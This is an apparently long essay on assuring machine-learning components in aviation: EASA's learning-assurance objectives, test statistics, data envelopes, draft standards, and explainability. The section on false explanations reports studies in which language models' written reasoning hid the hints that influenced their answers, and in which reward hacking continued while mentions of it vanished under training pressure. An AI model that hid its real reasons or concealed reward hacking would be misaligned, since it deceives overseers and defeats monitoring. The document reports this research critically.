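*Learning assurance* is EASA's equivalent, for learned components, of the planned checks developers make on ordinary software. When EASA introduced the idea, it described the main challenge as guaranteeing that training on samples "can generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data" (quoted in Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback*, 2021). In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat compared an early version of EASA's objectives with the tools his colleagues at NASA had built. The wording of the objectives has changed since, but their sequence is still a good guide.

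The applicant first defines the runway detector's function, how the crew will use it and under which conditions. A safety assessment then determines how each kind of error could affect the aircraft and how often that error is tolerable. This links the detector's errors to the hazard, which training examples do not do. For example, the limit on detecting a runway that isn't there might be a thousand times stricter than the limit on missing a real one.

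The *requirements for the component* come next, including a requirement to monitor whether it is still inside its domain. NASA had a tool that translates requirements from restricted English into temporal logic and checks whether any system could satisfy them all. Brat reported that the tool could not express probabilities, which many requirements for a learned component need because they concern frequencies ("wrong at most once in 100,000 images").

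*Data requirements* follow from the domain. The applicant lists everything that varies within it, such as airport, height, sun angle and wetness, and uses the list to decide which images to collect. People then check the labels and look for gaps. Alves and colleagues describe an experimental autopilot whose developers trained small networks on recordings of a human pilot in a simulator. The network for handling a fire learned from a single scenario. A data requirement that listed kinds of fire would have exposed the gap before training. Deciding how much data is enough is harder. Alves and colleagues cite a case in which two similar-looking training sets produced accuracies of 58 and 92 per cent.

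The applicant divides the data into three independent sets: a training set, a validation set that helps engineers choose between designs, and a test set that measures the final result. This independence is easily lost when the images come from video, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and a random split puts near-copies of the training images into the test set. NASA's team found that such a split made them far too confident in a network's accuracy. They wrote software that assigns whole blocks of video to one set or the other and discards the frames at the edges of each test block.

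*Training* needs a record of the network's design, the training settings and the stopping rule, and checks that the network has neither memorised its examples nor failed to learn from them. Because of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found, the evidence must also cover the specific weights that will be used in flight.

Tests of *generalisation* then estimate how the network will do on new inputs. EASA's early objectives asked for guarantees in numbers, which statistics can provide. With *m* independent test images from the same source as the images in service, and 95 per cent confidence,

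true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(3/2*m*)

For 10,000 images, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. Making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many images.

Brat objected to the words "from the same source". That assumption may be reasonable for software that predicts how fast aircraft climb, because next year's flights will resemble the many flights on record. For recognising runways, or debris on them, he expected images in service to differ from those in any dataset, in which case the formula gives false confidence. His team instead built a series of test sets, each less like the training data than the one before, and measured how quickly performance fell. This shows roughly how much inputs can differ from the training data before a network becomes unusable, but only for the kinds of difference the testers thought to try.

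To assess *robustness*, the applicant analyses the effect of small disturbances to the inputs and the model. Proofs of local robustness count as evidence, with the limits already described. The applicant must also check the trained network against each of its requirements.

Engineers can then freeze the network and turn it into code for the aircraft's computer. The conventional process works again from this point, because the frozen network describes exactly what the code must compute. A tester can give the network and the code the same image and compare their outputs. Agreement shows that the aircraft carries the network the engineers trained, but the case for the network itself depends on the domain, the data and the test results.

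### How much failure-free testing is enough

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and each failure is independent of the others. The probability of *n* hours without a failure is

*P*(no failures) = e^(−λ*n*)

Setting this probability to 5 per cent gives λ = 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of that length would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. The earlier figure of 30,000 school-bus encounters for a failure rate of one in 10,000 comes from this bound.

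| Rate to be shown | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| one crash in 165,000 miles | 495,000 miles |
| one failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) |

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion flight hours, a thousand aircraft would have to fly day and night for 340 years without a failure. A test programme of 100,000 hours without a failure shows, with the same confidence, only that the rate is below three in 100,000 hours, a limit 30,000 times the target.

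The first row is a benchmark for driving. Alves and colleagues doubted that anyone could assure autonomous systems in unpredictable surroundings to the level of today's aircraft. They suggested "at least as good as a human" as a plausible goal, which for cars might mean more than 165,000 miles between crashes. They would still hold the brakes and other conventional parts to the existing standard. A large fleet can drive the necessary miles quickly. If the 2,895 Waymo vehicles in NHTSA's inquiry each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 495,000 miles in under two days.

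However, a car exactly as good as the benchmark has only a 5 per cent chance of passing a test that allows no crashes, and a car must be more than four times as good to have an even chance. If one crash occurs, the required distance rises to about 783,000 miles. Counting all crashes together also hides their severity. Fatal crashes are several hundred times rarer per mile than crashes in general, so a similar test for them takes hundreds of millions of miles.

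The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant, failures are independent, somebody notices every failure, the software does not change, and the tests resemble service. For learned components, independence and resemblance are the hardest of these to justify. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 images. If a detector gets them all right and the tester counts each one as a separate test, the bound is one error in 36,000. But if the hour consists of 20 approaches, and the frames within each are so alike that the detector tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong, there have been only 20 independent tests and the bound is about 14 per cent.

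The mix of conditions in the test data also matters. If a system makes no errors on 300,000 independent test images, of which 100 show a wet runway, the upper bound on its error rate is one in 100,000 overall but 3 per cent for wet runways. The second figure matters to an airline in a rainy country.

Rare events cause the same problem in training. Alves and colleagues point out that airliner certification has to account for one-in-a-billion circumstances, which no feasible training set is likely to contain. Data from a million flight hours would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including an event that happens once in a billion hours. A conventional program can handle such an event if an engineer thinks of it and writes a requirement for it.

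### Aviation rules as of December 2026

Neither Europe nor the United States has a finished standard for learned components on aircraft. The closest is a document, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, that a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is drafting. Their presentation to an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the draft of August 2025. That draft covered only models that are trained on labelled examples (supervised learning) and stay frozen in service. It also went no higher than assurance level C, the level for software whose failure could have major but not hazardous or catastrophic effects. Developers can't use the document if the hazard analysis calls for a higher level.

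The committee said the restriction to level C guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. The amount of testing required also supports the restriction. Airliner designers usually aim for no more than one major failure in 100,000 hours, and a fleet can accumulate 300,000 failure-free hours. Being able to test for this rate matters because the draft takes what it calls a performance-based approach, in which "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Under DO-178C, by contrast, the software level determines how thorough the work must be and does not set a permitted error rate.

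Level C is well below what the ARIAS project intended. This limit also excludes the network in GE's runway-alignment study, which concerns a level A system, unless the rest of the aircraft can prevent a wrong angle from causing serious harm.

The committee had aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments, but it missed that date. As of early December, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information, worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

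EASA's proposal is broader but also unfinished. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's list of its recent AI work for the September 2026 conference did not include the second proposal.

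EASA publishes a Concept Paper of non-binding guidance alongside the proposed rules. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3, where a person may supervise from a distance or not be present at all. EASA still listed it as a proposal on 5 December. According to mefby's summary, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless its failure could be catastrophic. This would reward useful systems, but it would relax the checks because of a benefit that is hard to measure.

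The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* is a special condition for designs that the ordinary rules do not address. In it, the CAA judges the current specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate and draws on EASA's framework.

The US regulator, the FAA, has published a plan but no specifications of this kind. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) separates learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. The FAA expects the existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI, because they only require that equipment performs its function and that its failures are acceptable. The guidance on how to show that equipment meets them is not adequate, since designers can't derive a network's weights from higher-level requirements.

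The FAA wants to gain experience with low-risk uses first and to settle the criteria project by project. It thought methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years (2027 to 2029), and it expected learning systems to remain a research topic for more than three years. The research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. However, it covers work that ended in September 2024, so it provides little information about progress since the roadmap.

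### Checking whether an input resembles the training data

Evidence from data is most relevant to inputs like those in the data, so it is useful to know during a flight whether the current input resembles them. Alves and colleagues suggest building an *envelope*, a boundary that encloses all the training inputs, so that a simple program can check whether each new input lies inside.

A single boundary tends to be too generous. Suppose the training flights include level flight at 240 to 260 knots, and climbs of 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute at 150 to 200 knots. One box around everything runs from 150 to 260 knots and from level flight to 2,500 feet per minute. It therefore accepts a climb of 2,400 feet per minute at 255 knots, which is unlike anything in the data. An envelope with *modes* uses a separate box for each pattern. With *v* for airspeed and *c* for rate of climb, an input is inside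 if

(240 ≤ *v* ≤ 260 and −100 ≤ *c* ≤ 100) or (150 ≤ *v* ≤ 200 and 1,500 ≤ *c* ≤ 2,500)

Alves and colleagues describe an algorithm that builds modes from training data without needing them labelled. When a training input falls outside the current envelope, the algorithm either stretches an existing mode or starts a new one. The resulting envelope always encloses the training data, but it may be looser than it should be, and its modes may not match the real ones. The algorithm's inventors wanted to detect attackers feeding false data to sensors, and their results were encouraging. As of 2018, nobody had evaluated the method as a check on neural networks.

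An input inside the envelope can still produce a wrong output. One reason is that most of the envelope may be far from any training data. GE's runway network, for example, has 128 inputs. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the images that differ from some training image by at most 0.1 in every pixel fill less than one part in 10⁸⁴ of the box of all possible images. Most of that box is noise, but the figure shows that with many inputs, being inside the envelope can be weak evidence that an input resembles the training data. The check is much more informative for two inputs, such as speed and climb.

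A network can also give a different answer for an input that is very close to a training example. An envelope would probably accept the altered stop sign that a network classified as a birdcage. The envelope is also built from the inputs alone, so a green field may be well inside it even if the network learned to recognise runways by the grass beside them.

Other checks can catch some of these errors. A separate learned detector can look for signs that someone has manipulated an image, although Alves and colleagues did not know whether it would also work on images that are merely difficult. They also suggest checking each result against earlier frames. If a car's camera reports a stop sign in frame after frame and then a birdcage, the system can keep "stop sign" until the new result is stable. This handles a momentary error but not one that lasts for the whole approach to the sign.

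A warning that an input is outside the data's envelope is valuable because, without it, the system often gives a confident answer that no evidence supports. Engineers can set the boundary to err towards false alarms or towards missed warnings. They should also compare the envelope with the written domain of use, because an input inside the domain but outside the envelope shows a gap in the data.

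### Is the domain any easier to specify?

The obvious objection is that this only moves the problem of definition to the conditions of use. Somebody who can't define a runway in pixels probably can't define "snow on the runway" either, and the list of conditions that might matter has no natural end. The FAA's roadmap lists whether a designer can adequately describe the operating environment as a research question. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls defining the domains and tracing them through to the network a key remaining challenge. It finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into evidence about the learned component.

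The objection is weaker for some conditions than for others. In the runway detector's list, a dispatcher can check the airports and camera type before departure. Instruments measure height and descent angle, weather reports give the visibility, and a short calculation gives the sun's position. Only the snow and the clean lens require a person or a device to look. A domain is much easier to enforce if its limits can be checked without the network.

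Developers can also narrow the domain until the evidence is sufficient. If five conditions matter and each has four settings, there are 1,024 combinations. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 for every combination takes about 3,000 error-free tests each, or about three million in total. With two settings per condition, there are only 32 combinations, which take about 96,000 tests. Requirements for runways, for example, never have to be made precise if the system is used at only a few airports and is tested at all of them.

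Limiting the conditions of use is a good response, and it may be enough for low-risk functions. But a detector that works only on clear, dry days doesn't help the crew when they most need it. The limits also cover only conditions that somebody has listed. A domain defined by roads, speeds and weather would have included the street in Tempe where the Uber car killed a pedestrian, because Uber had chosen to test there. The designers had overlooked how people behave on such a street.

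An aircraft also cannot always stop when it leaves its domain. A car can usually pull over, although even this can go badly, as it did in the Cruise accident. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. Alves and colleagues explain that nobody can guarantee that any way of flying is safe without airspeed data, but a system replacing the pilot would still have to do something. They would accept weaker certification requirements for such situations, and would have air traffic control treat the aircraft as if its pilot had declared an emergency. They add that developers must not use the weaker requirements to avoid difficult cases that ought to meet the full standard. Defining a narrow domain is a tempting way to do this, because the more conditions a developer excludes, the more of the system's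 behaviour falls under the weaker requirements.

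## Why a system may have to justify its decisions

A detector that recognises runways by the grass beside them can pass every test at 12 grassy airports. Its measured error rate is low, and every input stays within its domain and the envelope of its training data. The developers will discover that it relies on grass only if they examine what its answers depend on. Alves and colleagues discuss explanations mainly as something the crew needs, because a system that replaces one pilot will sometimes have to tell the other why it did or did not do something. Assessors may need explanations even more than crews do, though that is harder to show.

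### Transparency, explanation and justification

A learned component can be completely transparent without anyone understanding why it makes its decisions. Alves and colleagues use *transparency* to mean access to the algorithm, the learned parameters and the mathematics behind a choice. GE's runway-alignment network has 2,256 weights, few enough that someone who had them and an image could do the multiplications by hand. They would get the same angle as the network, but the calculation would not show them what in the image had led to it. Developers and researchers find the weights and the mathematics interesting, but they are of no use to people who work with the system every day.

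An *explanation* is any account that helps a person understand how a model works or how it produced a result. It might be a map of the pixels that most affected the output, or a list of factors with their weights.

A *justification* is an explanation in the form of a reason. The pattern given by Alves and colleagues is roughly "since I saw X in context Y, I did Z". For example, a system might propose a diversion because a headwind will bring the fuel at the destination below the reserve. People can ask whether such a reason is:

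- *true*: will the fuel really be that low?
- *adequate*: does that much fuel, in that wind, call for a diversion?
- *faithful*: did the system propose the diversion *because of* the fuel?

A pilot can use the instruments to check whether the system's stated reason is true, and training and experience to judge whether it justifies the decision. But nobody in the cockpit can check whether the reason is faithful, meaning that the system actually made the decision for that reason.

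Assessors also talk about being justified in believing that an aircraft is safe. Their belief rests on all the evidence about the aircraft, and it does not require the aircraft to give reasons for what it does. For example, people can be justified in relying on a landing-gear horn even though the horn cannot explain why it sounded.

### The speed-brake dialogue

Speed brakes are panels that rise from an airliner's wings to increase drag. Alves and colleagues wrote a set of example requirements for them, mostly for an increasingly autonomous system that acts as pilot monitoring while a human flies. If the pilot orders the speed brakes and the conditions are right, the system confirms that they are deployed. If the conditions are wrong, it does not deploy them. It tells the pilot that the airspeed is too high, asks whether the pilot is sure, and warns that deployment could be hazardous.

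Another requirement covers refusals given without a reason. If the last message was that the speed brakes cannot be deployed and the pilot asks "Why", the system must answer that the aircraft has to be in approach mode. It must also be able to repeat an explanation. Whether the pilot can then overrule the system depends on how much authority the designers have given it.

The authors had accidents in mind. Cockpit recordings from several disasters contain first officers and flight engineers trying to alert the captain so indirectly that the captain understood too late. Crews are also caught out by things that automation does, or fails to do, without telling them. After a silent refusal, a pilot cannot tell a broken speed brake from an order that the system has judged unsafe, and the two call for different responses. Alves and colleagues therefore wrote a separate message for hardware faults.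 (As written, it goes to the pilot monitoring, which in that requirement is the IA system itself.)

The wording was only an illustration, but a captain who heard either reason for refusing in a simulator might well object. Airline pilots commonly use speed brakes during the descent, before the approach begins, and often because the aircraft is too fast. The captain's objection would be to the requirement rather than to the software. The requirement itself leaves these conditions unstated, so a captain has nothing to object to. A stated reason shows one of them to the person most likely to notice that it is wrong. Asking the system why is therefore an easy way to validate the requirement, at least when the answer gives the actual reason for the decision.

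In the dialogue the answer would be faithful because the decision is simple. The system compares the airspeed with a limit and refuses because that comparison failed. If a network trained on recorded flights made the decision instead, it might refuse because its output was 0.31 and the threshold was 0.5. That reason is transparent but useless to a pilot. The designers could add a program that picks the most plausible reason from a list. The pilot would then hear the same sentence about airspeed, even though airspeed might have had nothing to do with the refusal.

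The FAA is wary of treating a machine as a conversational partner. In its roadmap, it tells designers to treat AI as an algorithm, not a person, and rules out calling AI a copilot. It says pilots must understand that a system containing AI is not another human with whom they can "reason or negotiate". Alves and colleagues, by contrast, describe justification as communicating what the machine was thinking in the way a human would have thought it. The FAA has a point, because a system that talks like a first officer may lead the captain to expect a first officer's mistakes, when its malfunctions will be quite different. But a system can justify a decision without sounding human, for example by stating "Airspeed 310, limit 280".

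### From one reason to a class of cases

When a landing-gear horn passes a test at 499 feet, why does that tell anyone about 317 feet? It does because reviewers can read the code and see a single comparison with 500, so the program must treat every height below 500 alike. One test can stand for a whole class of inputs only if somebody knows that the program treats the members of the class in the same way. For a learned component, reading the weights does not provide this knowledge. That suggests an argument for why validation might need justification:

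1. Without a complete requirement, a successful test shows only that the output was acceptable in that case.
2. To extend the result to untested cases, assessors need grounds for expecting the component to handle them in the same way.
3. It would be good grounds if its decisions depended on features that matter (runway markings) and not on features that merely tend to accompany them (grass).
4. A justification identifies the features on which a decision depended.

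If the detector's answer depends on only five of the 30 yes-or-no features discussed earlier, the number of combinations to consider falls from more than a billion to 32.

However, assessors would have to know that the *same* five features decide the answer everywhere, and a justification concerns a single decision. "I reported a runway because I saw its markings" may be true and faithful today, but the detector may still respond to grass tomorrow when snow covers the markings. The argument depends on a general fact about the component, and justifications, like tests, only sample its behaviour, although each justification gives a reason as well as an output. The third premise also allows other grounds for extending a result. For example, a proof that covers a whole region of inputs, like those for ACAS Xu, lets engineers do so without anybody knowing why the network does what it does.

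Alves and colleagues do not go this far, but they call justification a crucial requirement for operating with a reduced crew. Most of their reasons concern the pilot, who needs to know when to rely on the system and when to overrule it. They want *calibrated* trust, which is based on experience of what the system can and cannot do. They also describe explanations as a powerful tool for detecting flaws in a model and biases in its data, checking individual predictions, and settling who is responsible after a failure. They note that people often discover a bias only after a system has produced unfair results in service.

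The claim that a learned component can't be validated unless it justifies its decisions goes beyond their view and needs defending.

### Is measured performance enough?

The committee drafting the joint American and European standard for learned components in aircraft would probably not accept a requirement that a system justify its decisions, because the committee's performance-based approach looks at error rates. The FAA's existing rules similarly require aircraft equipment to work safely, without requiring an explanation of why it works. According to the FAA's roadmap, there is also no information beyond a network's inputs and outputs that could explain its internal dynamics. The roadmap suggests, as one remedy, extensive stress testing of the component, followed by further tests of the system and the aircraft.

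Examiners treat pilots in much the same way. A candidate who lands well in the simulator passes, although no candidate can say exactly how they judge their height in the last few seconds.

This objection holds for moderate risks. If service conditions resemble the tests, enough failure-free hours are good evidence of reliability, whatever the component relies on. A detector that depends on grass works at airports with grass. But the tests don't show how it will perform if an airport replaces its grass with gravel, and no feasible test programme can establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

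The comparison with pilots is weaker than it looks because examiners already know a great deal about how people see and make mistakes. They can therefore infer a lot about a pilot's next thousand landings from a few good ones. They have no such knowledge about a new network, which may have learned to rely on something that no person would use.

For rare faults, conventional assurance depends on *p*, the probability in Rushby's formula that the software is fault-free. The grounds for *p* come largely from people, and the FAA says the usual techniques assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the design. A learned component has no such designer, and justifications from the component itself could fill part of the gap. But there is no accepted method for deriving a value for *p* from a set of good justifications. The performance-based approach does produce a number, though not the right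 one for the most critical systems.

### Skill that people cannot follow

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that astonished the commentators. Alves and colleagues quote one expert's verdict, "It's not a human move", and conclude that people build AI systems partly to exceed human performance, so there may be no explanation of how such a system works that humans can easily understand. If so, requiring a justification for every decision would rule out some of the best ones.

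But recognising a good decision is often much easier than seeing how anyone could have found it. A flight-planning program might search a million routes and propose an airport that no captain would have thought of. The captain can still check that the runway is long enough, the weather is above the minimum and the fuel will last. A Go move cannot be checked against a short list like this, because its value depends on the hundred moves that follow. The objection is therefore strong for decisions whose merits only show in the long run and fairly weak for decisions that have to stay within stated limits. Most of a pilot's decisions seem closer to the second kind, although picking a way through a line of thunderstorms may be an exception.

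Some situations leave no time for a system to explain its decisions. Airlines train pilots to follow collision-avoidance advice within seconds, and EASA's Concept Paper (Issue 02, published in March 2024) accepts that a real-time explanation brings no benefit in a time-critical situation. Engineers therefore have to justify such advice beforehand.

Designers could also forbid a system to do anything it cannot justify. The system would then perform somewhat worse, and Alves and colleagues leave the question of how much loss is acceptable to future research. I expect most regulators would willingly accept that loss for a passenger aircraft.

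### Explanations that are false

The most damaging objection is that an explanation can be clear and convincing but wrong about why the system acted as it did. Evidence for this first came from image networks and now also comes from language models.

#### Heat maps

A *saliency map* shows which parts of an image a network's answer depends on. In the simplest version, the importance of pixel *i* is

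|∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ|

where *s* is the network's score for its answer and *x*ᵢ is the brightness of the pixel. A pixel is important if a slight change in its brightness would change the score a lot. Other methods refine this idea, often to make the maps look cleaner.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested several saliency-map methods that were popular at the time. They reasoned that if a map reflects what a network has learned, then destroying what it has learned should change the map. In one test they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end. In another they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels, then compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

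Maps made from plain gradients (the formula above) and from a method called Grad-CAM changed, as they should. But Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps after the upper layers were randomized. Some maps also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects and involves no learning.

This could mislead anyone assessing a runway detector. An edge detector highlights the sides of the runway and the painted lines, which is what the assessor hopes to see. The map could therefore seem to show that a network relies on markings when it actually relies on grass. The sanity checks can expose a bad method, but passing them shows only that the map depends on the network's weights, not that it identifies the features the network uses.

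Even a faithful saliency map may be a poor justification for a decision. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, shows a photograph of a husky with one map for the answer "Siberian husky" and another for "transverse flute". The two maps look much the same. They show which parts of the image the network relies on, but not how it gets from those parts to either answer.

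#### Written reasons

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and the result resembles a justification far more closely than a heat map does. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often such reasoning mentions something that demonstrably influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, or an answer hidden in the data accompanying the question. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. They also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

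Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Both acknowledged it less often on harder questions. Claude's unfaithful reasoning averaged about 2,060 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 1,440 for its faithful reasoning, so a reader who took detail as a sign of honesty would have been misled.

In a further experiment, the team trained a model in six artificial settings where it could earn a high reward by exploiting a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The model learned to do so on more than 99 per cent of questions. In five of the six settings, its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time.

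The models were from early 2025, and the figures don't carry over to current ones. The hints were also easy to use without much reasoning, and a model that needs many written steps to solve a problem has less opportunity to leave out the steps that matter. But the design is important for any system that gives reasons, because it tests faithfulness without examining the system's internals. The evaluator changes the suspected cause, checks whether the decision changes, and then checks whether the stated reason mentions that cause.

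#### Training that hides the reason

Training a model not to write down bad reasons may make its bad behaviour harder to detect without reducing it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

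If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Hidden hacks roughly quadrupled, while an overseer who counted suspicious words would have reported a great improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the number of mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. This was a single small run, so the exact figures matter less than the direction.

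*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same caution applies to training a cockpit system on pilots' ratings of its justifications, because this would reward reasons that pilots like to hear, whether or not they were the system's real reasons.

### Decisions that contain their own reasons

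Rudin argues against attaching explanations to models that people cannot understand. If an explanation matched the original model in every case, she says, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, in one case in ten it explains a decision that the model did not make.

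She wants developers to use models that are interpretable from the start. One of her example models predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested, using three rules about age, sex and the number of earlier offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a complicated commercial tool that US courts have used. Anyone can read the rules, apply them by hand and dispute them.

This works well when the inputs already mean something, as airspeed and fuel do, but it is harder with images. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, and give reasons such as "this head looks like that head". A runway detector could point to threshold markings in the same way. The comparison is part of how such a network decides, so the reason is more faithful than a map made afterwards. But learned layers still determine what counts as looking alike,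 so a person can see which two patches the network matched but can't always tell whether it matched them on, for example, the shape of the markings or the colour of the light.

*Planners* offer another way to build in the reason. A planner takes a list of facts and derives an action from explicit rules. For the speed brakes, one such rule might be:

```
if airspeed > limit:
    deploy = no
    reason = "airspeed above limit"
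```

The line that blocks the deployment also produces the message, so the reason given cannot diverge from the decision. Engineers can review the rules as requirements, and after an incident they can check a record of which rules applied. According to EASA, some applicants are already turning back towards symbolic AI of this kind because of aviation's high safety standards.

A planner still depends on facts from elsewhere in the system. If a camera network classifies the taxiway as clear, the planner's reason, "I moved forward because the taxiway was clear", correctly describes how it decided but may be false. The Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe had failed to predict her path correctly. A flawless planner working from the same prediction could have accurately explained why it did not brake. Planners therefore move the problem from the decision to perception, where justification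 is hardest. This is still an improvement because it narrows down which part of the system is unexplained.

#### Looking for faults

An explanation that may not reflect how a system reached its decision can still be useful if people can test it. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that recognised horses in photographs. A heat map highlighted a small tag in the corner naming the picture's source, and about a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag. The classifier stopped recognising the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it classified a picture of a car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto it.

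Here the team used the map only to choose an experiment, and the experiment answered the question. If the map had been misleading, the team would have lost an afternoon. An assessor who suspects that a runway detector relies on grass can test that suspicion in the same way, by editing the grass out of some images. Suggesting experiments is also the use of explanations that Alves and colleagues support most directly.

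A collection of good-looking explanations is weak evidence that a component has no faults, even if the method that produced them is good at finding faults. Suppose that 1,000 randomly chosen decisions come with explanations that all point to runway markings. If the explanations are always faithful, assessors can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.3 per cent of decisions under those conditions rest on something else. If the method detects a bad reason only half the time, the limit doubles to about 0.6 per cent. If nobody knows how often it detects one, assessors cannot state a limit.

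### Explanations for engineers and explanations for crews

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, about how an application produces its results. It then divides explainability by audience.

| | Developers, certifiers and investigators | Pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers |
|---|---|---|
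| Purpose | link outputs to inputs, find bias and errors, support certification, investigate accidents | anticipate and understand the system's actions, and judge whether they are appropriate |
| What is explained | the whole model or a single output | outputs relevant to the task in hand |
| Detail | deep, including the model's inner workings | adjusted to expertise, workload and trust |
| Timing | during development or after the event | before, during or after an action, with groundwork in training |
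| Where it applies | every level of AI | from assistance with decisions upwards, as long as there is a human user |

In the last row, where the aircraft flies with no human user, EASA sees no need for operational explanations because there is nobody to receive them. The argument that a system must justify its decisions to earn the crew's trust therefore no longer applies, even though this is when the system has the most authority. Any remaining need for explanations is that of developers, certifiers and investigators, so the argument about validation matters more for a pilotless aircraft than for the reduced crew that Alves and colleagues considered.

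EASA wants explanations to help engineers detect leftover bias and to help show that the system has no unintended behaviour. Explanations can't show the latter alone, and EASA doesn't rely on them alone. It treats learning assurance as a prerequisite and considers explainability impractical without the confidence that learning assurance provides. It also expects explanation methods to support learning assurance. The two can reinforce each other, but an applicant who justified each mainly by the other would be arguing in a circle. EASA's examples of explanation methods for image networks include saliency maps, which it offers only as illustrations.

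Investigators also need a record. EASA expects the recorded data to be enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident, and to show when communication between the system and its user had deteriorated. On an aircraft, the data must be stored in a memory that survives a crash. Such a record provides transparency rather than justification, but it may be more useful to an investigator, because engineers can use the logged inputs and outputs to rerun the component and test their own theories about what influenced it.

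The operational side is close to the speed-brake dialogue. EASA wants users to be able to get an explanation, or more detail, on request. It also wants the system to inform them before it acts if the action affects the flight. For example, the system should tell the crew before it lowers the landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft performs. A pilot under pressure needs a short explanation, and one who trusts the system may accept less detail than one who doesn't. This is realistic, but it means the pilots who trust the system most are the least likely to notice a false reason. EASA told the September 2026 aviation conference that human operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little.

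EASA says a good operational explanation should be understandable, relevant, suitably detailed, timely and valid. Issue 02 describes ways an applicant might meet the first four requirements. It says in one sentence that the applicant should ensure validity, but suggests no method.

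## Checking behaviour in operation against a simpler model of safe flight

Alves and colleagues describe three ways to make a machine do a pilot's work: program it from detailed requirements for each phase of flight, train it on what human pilots do, or let it plan its own actions from a model of a complete flight. In all three cases, they think assurance is feasible only if an independent system checks the flight, as it happens, against a model of *safe flight*. This main proposal, which they call *pervasive monitoring*, builds on the fact that a crew can check whether the landing gear is still down at 10,000 feet, even if they cannot check whether a system's stated reason is the real one. Developers would still verify individual functions as far as they can, but they would no longer need a complete account of what the learned parts should do.

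### A short rule for the landing gear

A program that chooses when to retract the landing gear has a lot to take into account. It may need to leave the gear down to cool hot brakes, or because the crew might have to land again at once. The corresponding rule for safe flight can ignore all this. Alves and colleagues suggest that the gear should be up whenever the aircraft is more than 5,000 feet above the ground or flying faster than 250 knots, except in an emergency:

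G( *height* > 5,000 ∨ *speed* > 250 → *gear up* ∨ *emergency* )

where ∨ means "or".

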